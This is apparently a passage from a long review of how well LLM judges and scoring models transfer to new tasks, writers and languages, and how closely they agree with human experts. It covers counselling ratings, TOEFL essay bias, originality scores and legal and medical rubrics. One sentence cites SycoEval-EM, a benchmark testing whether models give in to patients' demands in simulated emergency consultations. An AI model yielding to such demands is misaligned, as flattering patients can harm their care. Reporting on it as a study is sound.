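Singh and colleagues recommend continual training as a balanced way to adapt, but only Llama clearly benefited. Mistral's accuracy on weaker and stronger models' answers became more equal, mainly because its accuracy on the weaker models' answers fell from 68.6% to 66.8%. The comparison with training from scratch is somewhat unfair, because continual training made one pass through the stronger models' answers and training from scratch made three.

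Judges trained only on stronger models' answers also did well on weaker models' answers. Their accuracy on those answers was between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above that of judges trained on them. A developer who can retrain from scratch therefore has little reason to keep the old judge.

### Labels from a model and labels from people

Singh and colleagues kept the same standard of correctness throughout. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, examined what happens when the labels come from somewhere else. They trained judges on Prometheus's 100,000 examples in English, Spanish and Basque. One of their tests, RECON, closely resembles the training data, because GPT-4o wrote its answers to match target scores. For the other, FLASK, three people scored each answer. These are the English correlations for two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama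 adapted for Basque:

| | RECON, before training | RECON, after | FLASK, before training | FLASK, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.526 | 0.841 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.594 | 0.440 |

Training improved the small model on both tests, but it made the large one worse at matching human scores. The large model showed the same pattern in Spanish and Basque. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.844 on RECON and 0.684 on FLASK. Comparing the judges on RECON alone would have favored the fine-tuned Latxa over GPT-5.2, even though Latxa was much worse at predicting human scores.

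With each pass through the training data, Latxa 70B gave the top score more often. It became slightly better at scoring conciseness and readability, and worse at scoring factuality and logical correctness. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model gained from almost any examples because it lacked the knowledge to judge well, while the large model already judged fairly well and lost some of that ability.

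### Wider scores are not better scores

Even training a judge on human ratings from the same source as the test questions may not bring its scores much closer to human scores. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on human ratings of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then tested them on different questions from the same source. The table shows the spread of the judges' scores as a share of the human spread, and the angle between the two sets of scores, where 90° means no relationship.

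| | Spread | Angle | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.319 | 87.7° | 0.081 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.624 | 88.3° | 0.122 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.074 | 87.1° | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuned, then preference training | 1.078 | 87.1° | 0.132 |

(The angle covers four criteria at once, so it can't be converted directly into the correlation.)

Before training, the judges bunched their scores together. Afterwards, they used about as much of the scale as people did. A wider spread can look like an improvement even when the judge agrees no better with people. Suppose people give four answers 1, 4, 2 and 5, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 4 and 4. The judge's scores have about a third of the human spread, and the correlation is 0.32. If training stretches the judge's scores to 2, 2, 5 and 5, their spread nearly matches the human spread, but the correlation is still 0.32 because the judge ranks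 the answers as before. Its average squared error rises from 2.5 to 3.5 because its mistakes are now more extreme.

If the judge and people give the same average score, the error depends only on the spread and the correlation:

average squared error / variance of human scores = 1 + spread² − 2 × spread × correlation

The error is smallest when the spread of a judge's scores equals their correlation with human scores, so a judge with a weak correlation should keep its scores close to the average. If the figures in the table described a single judge, fine-tuning would raise its error from 1.05 to 1.88. Giving every answer the average human score would produce an error of 1.

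Mukherjee and colleagues also divided the change in each model's scores into parts. Movement towards the human scores never made up more than 3.5% of the change. For two of the models, 17% to 30% of the change was stretching like that in the example, and most of the rest was reshuffling unrelated to the human scores. These are shares of squared distances, which make small movements look even smaller. The correlation rose by more than half, though from a very low base.

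The best result, a correlation of 0.184, came from a trained judge that also had human-rated examples in its prompt, but Mukherjee and colleagues tried this combination with only one model. These data also have no human baseline.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Reinforcement learning is easiest when an answer key can supply the reward, as in mathematics and code. It would be useful if a judge trained on such tasks could also judge advice or fiction. The clearest test would be to train a judge only on checkable tasks and evaluate it on open-ended ones.

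*CodeScaler* (2026) comes close to testing this, although the model it trained only on code is a reward model, which outputs a number instead of a written verdict. On RM-Bench, the model beat SkyworkRM-8B, a general reward model, by 76.9% to 73.6% on code, 79.9% to 75.0% on mathematics and 83.0% to 80.6% on chat. The gain on chat is good evidence of transfer, but RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect subtle differences in content despite differences in style. Learning to find bugs in code might well help with that without helping a judge tell a moving story from a dull one.

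Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 5,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 chat prompts. For each chat prompt, they had a model answer a distorted version and labelled that answer as the worse one. They tested J1 on pairs with checkable answers from five benchmarks and on human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Accuracy (%) | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
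| Mathematics (MATH) | 62.9 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 86.0 |
| Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 56.3 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 79.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 50.1 | 53.1 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 52.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 |
| Human preferences | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The larger J1 judge improved on all five checkable benchmarks, including science and code, which had no dedicated section in the training data. Its accuracy on human preferences rose by only 0.4 points, which could be chance even with about 10,000 pairs. The small gain is surprising because over three-quarters of the training prompts were ordinary chat. But the chat labels only rewarded J1 for noticing which answer addressed the question, and most chatbots in real comparisons do address it.

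There may also have been little left to gain. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, reached only 68.0% on the same preferences, and the smaller J1, which started lower, gained 3.9 points. Whitehouse and colleagues say J1 beats R1 on tasks without checkable answers, which is true of some categories in another benchmark, RewardBench, but not of these human preferences.

Creative writing is a harder test, because one text can be better than another even when the worse one contains no mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, screened for errors and large differences in length. Trained annotators rated them for creativity and style. Prompted models chose the text the annotators preferred 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing.

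The 81.8% that the abstract reports for judges that reason before choosing comes from a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese. Two other judges from RM-R1, a family trained by reinforcement learning, scored between 50% and 63% across the two languages, so the shared training method can't explain the high score by itself. The starting model may account for much of the difference, but the study didn't test the models before they were trained as judges.

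*LitBench* (2025), by contrast, found that adding written reasoning to its trained judges lowered their accuracy on creative writing to 72%. Its labels came from Reddit upvotes, which may reflect different qualities from the annotators' ratings. Judges trained on these labels did beat prompted models, so training on examples of the relevant kind of writing may matter more than training to reason.

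The evidence is more encouraging for transfer between formats, where Prometheus failed. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares judges of images on a pairwise format that was absent from their training. The judge trained by SFT performed poorly. The one trained by reinforcement learning on several tasks chose correctly 82.2% of the time for safety, but only 60.6% for how well an image matched its description.

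Rewarding good reasons as well as correct verdicts may also help. *Judging the Justification* (2026) starts from human preferences on general, scientific, coding and multilingual questions. Some of its training examples pair two judgements that both reach the correct verdict, with the better-justified one marked as preferred. Adding these examples raised accuracy by up to 6.2 points, where a pair counts as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders. Training on justifications should make it harder for a judge to succeed through a shortcut, although someone still has to decide what counts as a good justification.

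### Broader training data

A developer can try to cover more tasks in training instead of relying on transfer. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) replaces the prompts in existing judging data with templates from many other evaluations and adds general instruction data. This should make it harder for the judge to ignore the prompt, which the early judges seemed to do.

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used 2.5 million examples to train a family of judges called FARE. The examples covered five kinds of judging, including comparing answers, grading them and finding the faulty step in a solution. Their subjects ranged from chat and safety to mathematics, code and the use of software tools. For each example, the judge wrote four judgements, and the researchers trained it on one that reached the correct verdict.

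The 20-billion-parameter version did better than gpt-oss-20B, the OpenAI model it started from, on all five benchmarks of paired answers. Four of the gains were between 0.6 and 6.5 points. On the fifth benchmark, When2Call, which tests judgements about tool use, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 76.7%. Two RM-R1 judges scored 20% and 24% on When2Call, below the 25% expected from guessing.

FARE's large gain on tool use is weak evidence of transfer, because Xu and colleagues had created tool-use training examples by inserting errors into correct tool calls. RM-R1's reasoning evidently didn't make up for a lack of relevant training data. Broad training seems to work largely by leaving fewer subjects outside the training domain. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge will work on a subject nobody thought to include.

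*JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialized judges did not consistently beat general models across four benchmarks, and that judges trained only by reinforcement learning did worse than supervised judges of similar size. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5 with a prompt scored 84.9% on JudgeBench, compared with 64.3% for FARE-20B. FARE is far smaller and cheaper to run, so it may still be the better choice for a developer with millions of answers to check.

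Before using a fine-tuned judge on new material, a developer can test both the judge and its original model on the same labelled sample. For Latxa 70B, this test would have shown that the original model's judgments were closer to people's. The comparison can also help show whether a judge does worse on new material because its training transfers poorly or because the answers are harder to judge, as it did in Singh and colleagues' data.

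## Does scoring of human work transfer to new tasks and writers?

A medical school that teaches students how to talk to patients may have only about 50 practice conversations that an expert has rated. That is very little data for building a scoring system, so the school may want to use ratings from other programs. A testing company has a similar problem when it introduces a new essay topic and has no scored essays on it.

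### Ratings from other counselling programs

Hallmen and André tested the first case in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*. They used 195 simulated conversations from one German university. Medical students advised a patient worried about a tick bite in 57 of them and spoke to a parent unsure about vaccinating a baby in another 53. In the other 85, trainee teachers discussed a school matter with a parent. An expert gave each conversation an overall rating from 1 to 5.

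Four LLM judges read the transcript and rate parts of the student's performance, such as empathy, paraphrasing and structure. Each judge is a small open model with a fixed list of five or eight questions. A regression formula then predicts the expert's rating from these 26 scores and measures of voice, gaze and facial expression. Only the formula is fitted to the experts' ratings, so the study tests whether calibration transfers.

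Hallmen and André fitted the formula to two of the collections and tested it on the third. For comparison, they fitted it to four-fifths of a single collection and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every conversation had a prediction. The table shows Spearman correlations with the experts' ratings, averaged over the three test collections.

| | Full system | Judges' scores only |
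|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the other two collections | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| Fitted to a smaller sample from the other two | 0.506 | 0.508 |
| Fitted within the same collection | 0.420 | 0.466 |
| Lead of the other collections, tested on the same fifths | +0.065 | +0.006 |

It would be surprising if a program's own ratings were less useful than those of other programs. The other two collections have more conversations (110 to 142, compared with 42 to 68), but most of their lead remains in the second row, where the numbers are equal.

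Much of the rest probably arises because the third row combines predictions from five formulas, each fitted to a different set of conversations. Suppose the ratings in a collection average 3.5, and one fifth averages 3.9. The formula for that fifth is fitted to the other four-fifths, which average only 3.4, so it starts from a lower average than usual. This lowers the correlation across the whole collection even if each formula ranks its own fifth well.

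Testing both formulas within each fifth removes this problem. The lead then falls to 0.065 for the full system and almost disappears for the judges' scores. The safest conclusion is that other programs' ratings were about as useful as the program's own, which is encouraging for a school that has no ratings of its own.

The full system's remaining lead may come from the voice and face measures, which add 28 inputs to a formula fitted on few conversations. In the main comparison, the same actor could also appear in both the fitting and the test conversations. When Hallmen and André kept all of an actor's conversations in the same set, the full system's correlation within the vaccination collection fell from 0.380 to 0.205. With the judges' scores alone, the correlation fell only from 0.423 to 0.401.

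A change of profession seems to matter little. On the tick-bite conversations, a formula fitted only to the teacher conversations reached 0.488, and one fitted only to the vaccination conversations reached 0.485. On the vaccination conversations, the formula fitted to the teacher conversations did slightly better than the one fitted to the tick-bite conversations (0.507 compared with 0.469), perhaps because there were more teacher conversations.

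### Ranks and marks

In the medical conversations, the system's scores correlated with the expert's at 0.485 and 0.517. These correlations were higher than those for ratings by the actors who played the patient or parent (0.33 and 0.47) and for the students' ratings of themselves (0.31 and 0.29). Experts who rated the same conversations agreed much more closely with each other, with reliabilities of 0.77 to 0.85.

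The predictions also vary too little, with a standard deviation of 0.44 compared with 0.99 for the experts' ratings. The average prediction was 3.28 for conversations that an expert had rated 2 and 3.94 for those rated 5. The two conversations rated 1 averaged 3.52, higher than those rated 2. Two cases are too few to prove much, but a program that wants to find its weakest students shouldn't rely on these scores alone. Hallmen and André recommend using them to decide which recordings to watch first, not to give marks.

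The experts also changed one of the target scales from five points to four after the first 24 teacher conversations, and no conversation was rated on both versions. With an earlier version of the system, the correlation for this collection ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 depending on how the researchers converted the ratings. They chose a conversion that gave 0.53, close to the 0.51 they found when they analyzed the two periods separately. That check is sensible, but it means that the model's performance influenced the choice of target.

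All the conversations were role-plays in German at one university. The three programs also rate similar things. The two medical collections share a rating instrument and one expert, and the teachers' questionnaire covers many of the same techniques, such as paraphrasing and active listening. The study therefore doesn't show that the formula would work for a program with a different idea of good counselling.

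### Questions from the experts' instruments

The choice of questions made a large difference. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the only judge, five generic questions about qualities such as clarity and engagement gave a correlation of 0.321 on new collections. Eight questions drawn mainly from the medical instruments gave 0.414. Adding the instruments' descriptions of each score level raised the correlation only to 0.418.

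The last comparison is well controlled because only the level descriptions changed. The gain from 0.321 to 0.414 is harder to explain because the second list has eight questions instead of five, and one of them is for an overall grade, which is what the formula has to predict. Testing a list of eight generic questions, including one for an overall grade, would show how much of the gain comes from the experts' choice of topics.

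Questions about observable behavior were the most stable across collections. Scores for whether a conversation moved through all its stages correlated with the expert's rating at 0.33 to 0.44 in every collection. For a question about empathy, adapted closely from the medical instrument, the correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.23. No question had an average correlation above 0.39, so the 0.523 for the four judges comes from combining many weak measures whose errors partly cancel out.

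Small pilot tests can mislead researchers choosing between prompts. On 30 conversations, telling the judge to use the whole scale raised the correlation for coherence from 0.35 to 0.53. On all 195, it rose only from 0.35 to 0.39, and the correlations for two other questions fell.

### Essays on new topics

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) examines transfer to new essay topics. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on human scores for 480 TOEFL essays, each answering a prompt about either the value of cooperation or choosing subjects to study. The model then scored 12,100 essays on eight other prompts, 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups.

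The public data include only a band for each essay: low (scores of 1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The model's band matched the human band for 77.8% of the essays, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.702. All but two of its errors were off by one band. Its ratings tended toward the middle, as did those of the prompted models in OpRaise's study of university essays, and it rated 42% of the low essays medium.

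Kappa ranged only from 0.677 to 0.730 across the eight prompts. Gayed judged two of them to be close in theme to the training prompts. The model did about as well on those two (0.716) as on the other six (0.698), so it had clearly learned more than what makes a good essay about cooperation.

The test includes no essays on the two training prompts, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost on new topics. Gayed cites another team's study, in which models reached 0.81 on the same three bands after training on 3,192 essays from the same collection and with the same eight prompts. Some of the difference may come from familiar topics, but those models also had more than six times as many training essays.

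The new prompts were also similar in form to the old ones. All ten ask whether the writer agrees or disagrees with a statement, and the same rubric applies to each. A model could score essays on all ten accurately and still be poor at scoring a story, a lab report or a summary of a lecture. A clear thesis with personal examples earns marks in this kind of TOEFL essay but would be out of place in a lab report.

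### Results by first language

The table shows the model's offset for each language group. The offset is the average difference, in standard deviations, between the model's scores for the group's essays and its scores for all essays that human raters put in the same band.

| First language | Kappa | Medium essays placed correctly | High essays placed correctly | Offset | Training essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
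| German | 0.531 | 63.6% | 85.6% | +0.55 | 26 |
| French | 0.628 | 76.4% | 79.3% | +0.32 | 23 |
| Hindi | 0.629 | 79.3% | 79.8% | +0.29 | 13 |
| Spanish | 0.671 | 84.2% | 75.1% | +0.11 | 52 |
| Italian | 0.681 | 83.9% | 70.6% | −0.01 | 5 |
| Turkish | 0.706 | 86.7% | 74.4% | −0.01 | 9 |
| Telugu | 0.671 | 89.2% | 68.6% | −0.10 | 7 |
| Chinese | 0.625 | 89.4% | 57.5% | −0.23 | 83 |
| Arabic | 0.687 | 89.8% | 59.3% | −0.24 | 30 |
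| Japanese | 0.679 | 91.9% | 51.6% | −0.34 | 50 |
| Korean | 0.703 | 88.5% | 57.7% | −0.34 | 56 |

The model placed nearly half of the high Japanese essays in a lower band, compared with about one in seven of the high German essays. Overall agreement doesn't reveal this difference. It was between 75.6% and 79.8% for every group, because the model was more accurate on the medium Japanese essays. That accuracy doesn't help a Japanese student who needs a high score to enter a university.

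Kappa is a poor guide to fairness here too. Korean writers have one of the highest kappas and Turkish writers have a similar one, but Korean writers have the joint lowest offset while Turkish writers have almost none. Only 15 of the 1,100 German essays were rated low, and this narrow spread helps explain why German has the lowest kappa.

Comparing results across prompts could not have revealed any of this. If each prompt attracts a similar mix of writers, a preference for German writers over Japanese ones affects agreement by about the same amount on every prompt, however large the preference is.

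The number of training essays doesn't explain the offsets. Spanish and Korean had almost the same number of essays but opposite offsets, and Chinese had the most essays but a negative offset. These counts can't show whether the human scores on the training essays already favored some groups.

Gayed considers two other explanations. The model may respond to features of writing that come from a writer's first language but aren't part of the rubric. Or the essays may really differ in quality, because a band covers a range. If high-band essays by German speakers mostly deserve a 5 and those by Japanese speakers mostly deserve a 4, the difference in the model's scores is correct.

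The published shares of low, medium and high essays in each region allow a rough check on the second explanation. If human scores in each region followed a bell curve fitted to those shares, European essays would average about 0.02 points more than East Asian ones in the low band, 0.09 more in the medium band and 0.21 more in the high band. The model's gaps in the same bands were 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30.

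Errors in the human ratings would widen the real gaps somewhat. An essay rated medium is more likely to deserve a high rating if it comes from a group that writes many high-quality essays. Real differences could therefore explain much of the gap in the high band, but probably not all of the gap in the other two bands. To settle the question, researchers would need the original scores or new ratings for a sample of the essays.

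### Rules for writing a rubric

A prompted judge can also reuse written rules from an earlier task. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten short-answer questions with about 17,000 human-scored answers. A small Qwen model writes a rubric for a question and uses it to score a batch of answers. GPT-5.4 then examines the errors and revises the general rules for writing rubrics. The system keeps the revision only if scores from a new rubric agree better with human scores on a separate set of answers.

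The rules can't refer to the content of the question, so they should work on other questions too. Wang and colleagues tested this by using the rules optimized on each question to write rubrics for the other nine. They did this with three starting instructions: a single sentence, a short paragraph and a five-step procedure. Depending on the starting instruction, 62% to 76% of the transfers beat the starting rules on the new question, with a median gain of 11% to 18%.

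The table compares this with optimizing directly on the new question. The kappas are averages calculated from the published results for the ten questions.

| Starting instruction | Kappa with the starting rules | Kappa after optimizing on the same question | Transfers that matched those optimized rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.455 | 0.619 | 3% |
| Short paragraph | 0.415 | 0.596 | 16% |
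| Five steps | 0.433 | 0.574 | 27% |

Beating the starting rules is an easy test. The same model averaged 0.490 with no rubric, so rubrics written with the starting rules made it worse on average. A gain of 11% to 18% would bring the scores back to roughly the no-rubric level. The experts' rubrics averaged 0.548, but they also did worse than no rubric on four of the ten questions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that starting with a detailed procedure makes the learned rules easier to transfer, though they perform somewhat worse on the original question. This is plausible, because a fixed procedure limits how closely the rules can be tailored to one question. But the five-step procedure also led to the weakest optimized rules, so the transferred rules had a lower score to match. The published percentages don't separate these two effects.

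The rules failed most clearly when the new question needed a different kind of judgement. On one question, scorers judge how critical a student's stance is, which is a matter of degree. The paragraph and the five steps both tell the model to list the elements of a correct answer and look for them. Starting from the paragraph, optimizing made the rubric stricter, and the number of answers that people scored 1 and the model scored 0 rose from 11 to 82. The single sentence, which doesn't mention elements, gave the best result on this question.

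### Originality scores for human and AI ideas

Psychologists often measure originality with the Alternate Uses Task, which asks people to think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. OCSAI and CLAUS are language models fine-tuned to score the answers. OCSAI was trained on human ratings of 27,217 responses in nine data sets. Its website, Open Creativity Scoring, reports correlations with human raters of up to 0.81 and describes this as close to the limit set by how well the raters agree with each other.

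In *CAP*, Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues (2025) trained and validated CLAUS on 136,621 responses. On responses outside its training data, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65 to 0.77, depending on the language. Sun et al. (2023) found that trained models could recognize creative answers to unseen prompts, which is evidence of transfer to new objects. But the platform that hosts CLAUS offers a fixed list of objects, and Patterson and colleagues say this is important for accurate scoring.

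Scoring transferred less well when the author changed. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) asked 81 Italian-speaking psychology students for unusual uses of a shoe and a fork, and gave the same task to GPT-4o in 81 separate chats. The students produced 1,265 ideas and GPT-4o produced 3,548. Two trained raters scored the ideas for originality from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from.

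*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (April 2026), by most of the same team, used OCSAI, CLAUS and a prompted GPT-4o to score these ideas. OCSAI's scores correlated with the human raters' scores at 0.59 for the students' ideas but only 0.28 for all the ideas together. The language, objects and raters were the same in both cases, so the drop must come from adding GPT-4o's ideas.

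Part of the drop could still be a statistical effect, because automatic scores can't correlate strongly with human ratings that hardly vary. The human raters gave 94% of all the ideas a score of 2, and 98% of GPT-4o's ideas scored between 1 and 2. The average scores are better evidence of a problem, because all three automatic scorers ranked GPT-4o's ideas above the students', while the human raters ranked the more original students first.

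GPT-4o's answers often add detail to an idea. For example, an answer might propose a portable Zen garden in a shoe, then describe the sand, the pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks. Domanti and colleagues cut each answer to its core idea, here just the Zen garden, and had the three systems score the ideas again. In the table, students count as more or less original according to each scorer's own ratings.

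| Average originality | GPT-4o's ideas | More original students | Less original students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, full answers | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI, full answers | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| OCSAI, core ideas | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS, full answers | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| CLAUS, core ideas | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o, full answers | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4o, core ideas | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

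Shortening the answers moved the more original students ahead of GPT-4o for all three scorers, though for OCSAI the difference was small and narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-4o's scores changed the most, falling by 1.43 points for its own ideas and only about 0.3 for those of either group of students.

Domanti and colleagues call the original pattern a self-preference bias and report that it disappeared once they controlled for detail. "Self-preference" is a misleading name for the pattern in CLAUS's scores, because CLAUS is a scoring model and didn't produce any of the ideas. A preference for detailed answers explains its scores better.

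The bias may also remain for OCSAI. Each scorer's own ratings decide which students are "more original", so this group's average is high almost by definition. If the two groups of students are combined, OCSAI's average score for their core ideas is about 2.63, still below the 2.77 for GPT-4o's. CLAUS scores students and GPT-4o about equally, and only GPT-4o as a scorer gives the students clearly higher scores.

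This reading also makes the new result easier to reconcile with two earlier studies that Domanti and colleagues describe as conflicting. In one, adjusting for length reduced OCSAI's preference for ideas that people produced with ChatGPT. In the other, OCSAI still preferred AI ideas after the researchers shortened them. Length and detail probably explain only part of its preference.

The human raters never scored the shortened ideas, so it's unclear whether the automatic scorers were wrong to reward detail. Creativity researchers usually treat elaboration as separate from originality, so a scorer of originality shouldn't reward it. But detail can also be what makes an idea clever. If the human raters had also given the shortened ideas lower scores, some of the reward for detail would have been justified.

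### What the successful transfers share

In the counselling and TOEFL studies, the topic changed, but the people were still students or test-takers doing the same kind of task, and the experts still rewarded similar things. The originality scorers were given a familiar task but a new kind of author, which writes longer and more detailed answers than most people do. The judges' error rates also changed with the author in Fiedler's biology test.

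Experiments that changed one thing and left the rest alone have directly tested only a few causes. Cutting detail from the ideas changed how the originality scorers ranked people and GPT-4o, so detail affects their scores. In the counselling study, quoting the instruments' level descriptions made almost no difference, but correcting the speaker labels made a large one. A microphone failure had mixed the two voices in the vaccination recordings, and software assigned 16.1% of the segments to the wrong person. When Hallmen and André corrected this, the judges' correlation on those conversations rose from 0.402 to 0.486. Without the correction, they could easily have blamed the low correlation on the change of domain.

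Scoring the construct in parts may have contributed to the counselling result, but it can't be necessary for transfer, since Gayed's model gives a single overall score and still works on new topics. OCSAI and CLAUS also give single scores, so their trouble with AI ideas might come from the lack of separate parts or from the new authors. Researchers could test this by having a judge separately score the uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness of each idea, the three qualities that the human raters were told to consider.

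The importance of similar rating instruments is also a conjecture, because all the counselling collections used similar ones. A fairer test would use a program whose experts value something else, such as how firmly a student refuses an unreasonable request. If a formula fitted to the three existing collections ranked those students well, it would be measuring something more general than the techniques the current instruments share.

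## How well do judges agree with specialists?

Scoring a legal opinion or a treatment plan takes some knowledge of law or medicine. A prompted judge has no judging examples from these fields, so any knowledge it has of them comes from general training. Researchers usually test whether that is enough by comparing its verdicts with those of practising specialists.

### Dietitians and clinical psychologists

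Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 requests for advice about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field, overall and on two more specific questions per request. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers on the same questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told it to act as an expert in the field. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the specialists; guessing would give 50%.

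| | Diet, ordinary prompt | Diet, expert prompt | Mental health, ordinary prompt | Mental health, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalization | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time overall, and the psychologists 72%. GPT-4 was below both groups with either prompt.

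The effect of the expert prompt is too small and uneven to mean much. GPT-4's overall figures are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 requests counted once. If so, GPT-4 agreed with the specialists on just one more request in each field when given the prompt. The other rows each cover only about ten requests per field, so even the fall from 70% to 40% for clarity represents only about three requests.

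The specialists' comments suggest that a lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms, and GPT-4 often missed such dangers. But the specialists also wanted short, simple answers, while GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. An LLM judge could have that preference even with a psychologist's knowledge.

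Ten lay people per field then made the overall choice on the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, and 76% when given the expert prompt. Szymanski and colleagues suspect the agreement is this high because developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences. That may be right, though lay people might also agree with each other more than specialists do, which would make their choices easier to match.

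### Criteria that supply the knowledge

Later studies report that LLM judges agree with specialists at a rate much closer to that at which specialists agree with each other, but the judges' task was different. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in finance and law, each with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. For 101 of these tasks, two experts and three LLM judges then decided which criteria the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met.

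| | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Macro F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", however common each is. For "met",

F1 = 2 × criteria both call met / (2 × criteria both call met + criteria they disagree on)

and macro F1 is the average of this and the same figure for "not met". The comparison is fair to the experts, because it matches each judge with one expert at a time and so gives the judge no advantage from a pooled label.

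GPT-4.1 scores slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1. However, the two expert figures can't both describe the same set of verdicts. For any two raters giving yes-or-no verdicts, kappa is at least 2 × macro F1 − 1. GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.605 is just above its minimum of 0.604, but the experts' macro F1 of 0.813 requires a kappa of at least 0.626, and their reported kappa is lower than that. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4.1 or the second expert agreed more closely, although the difference is small either way.

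*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of criteria for 649 questions on Chinese law. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, and three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge agreed with an expert on 79.36% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589. This matches the PRBench experts' kappa by coincidence and doesn't show that the judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. Showing that would require a comparison with the three experts' agreement with each other on the same criteria.

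One LexRubric question is about who gets paid first when three parties have claims on the same car. The owner mortgaged the car to B, who registered the mortgage. The owner later handed the car to C as a pledge, and a repairer, D, is now keeping it over an unpaid bill. One criterion awards ten points for stating that D comes first, B second and C third. The lawyer who wrote this criterion had to know Chinese property law, but the judge only has to check whether the answer gives that order.

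Akyürek and colleagues deliberately require each criterion to cover a single point and to contain all the information needed to score it. Much of the specialist judgement is therefore already in the rubric, and a high kappa mainly shows that the judge can tell whether a text contains a stated point. That is useful, but criteria can catch only the errors that their writers foresaw. If an answer about the car gives the right order and then invents a filing deadline, and no criterion mentions deadlines, the judge and the lawyer will both give it full marks.

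Agreement is also high on well-defined tasks in medicine. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians classified patients' conversations with an AI about their surgery, using the same four categories. They agreed 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to patients' demands in 95 simulated emergency consultations. The majority verdict of three judges had kappas of 0.957 and 0.936 with two clinicians, who had a kappa of 0.936 with each other. However, the judges never used the label "avoidance", which the two clinicians gave to 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations.

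Judges did much worse when they had to compare whole answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), leading models repeated specialists' comparisons of answers to doctors' real questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best but not on the order of the rest. When several models judged together, their average correlation with the specialists was −0.067, which is essentially no relationship.

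### Two groups of physicians

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges against far more physicians. Each of its 2,500 Chinese medical cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria. For 250 of the cases, two separate groups of physicians marked answers from the same 11 models, which gave 82,500 verdicts per group. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the second had 45, nearly all more senior. The figures are macro F1 scores.

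| | With first group | With second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The two groups averaged 0.772 with each other, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54. Both prompted judges were close to that level.

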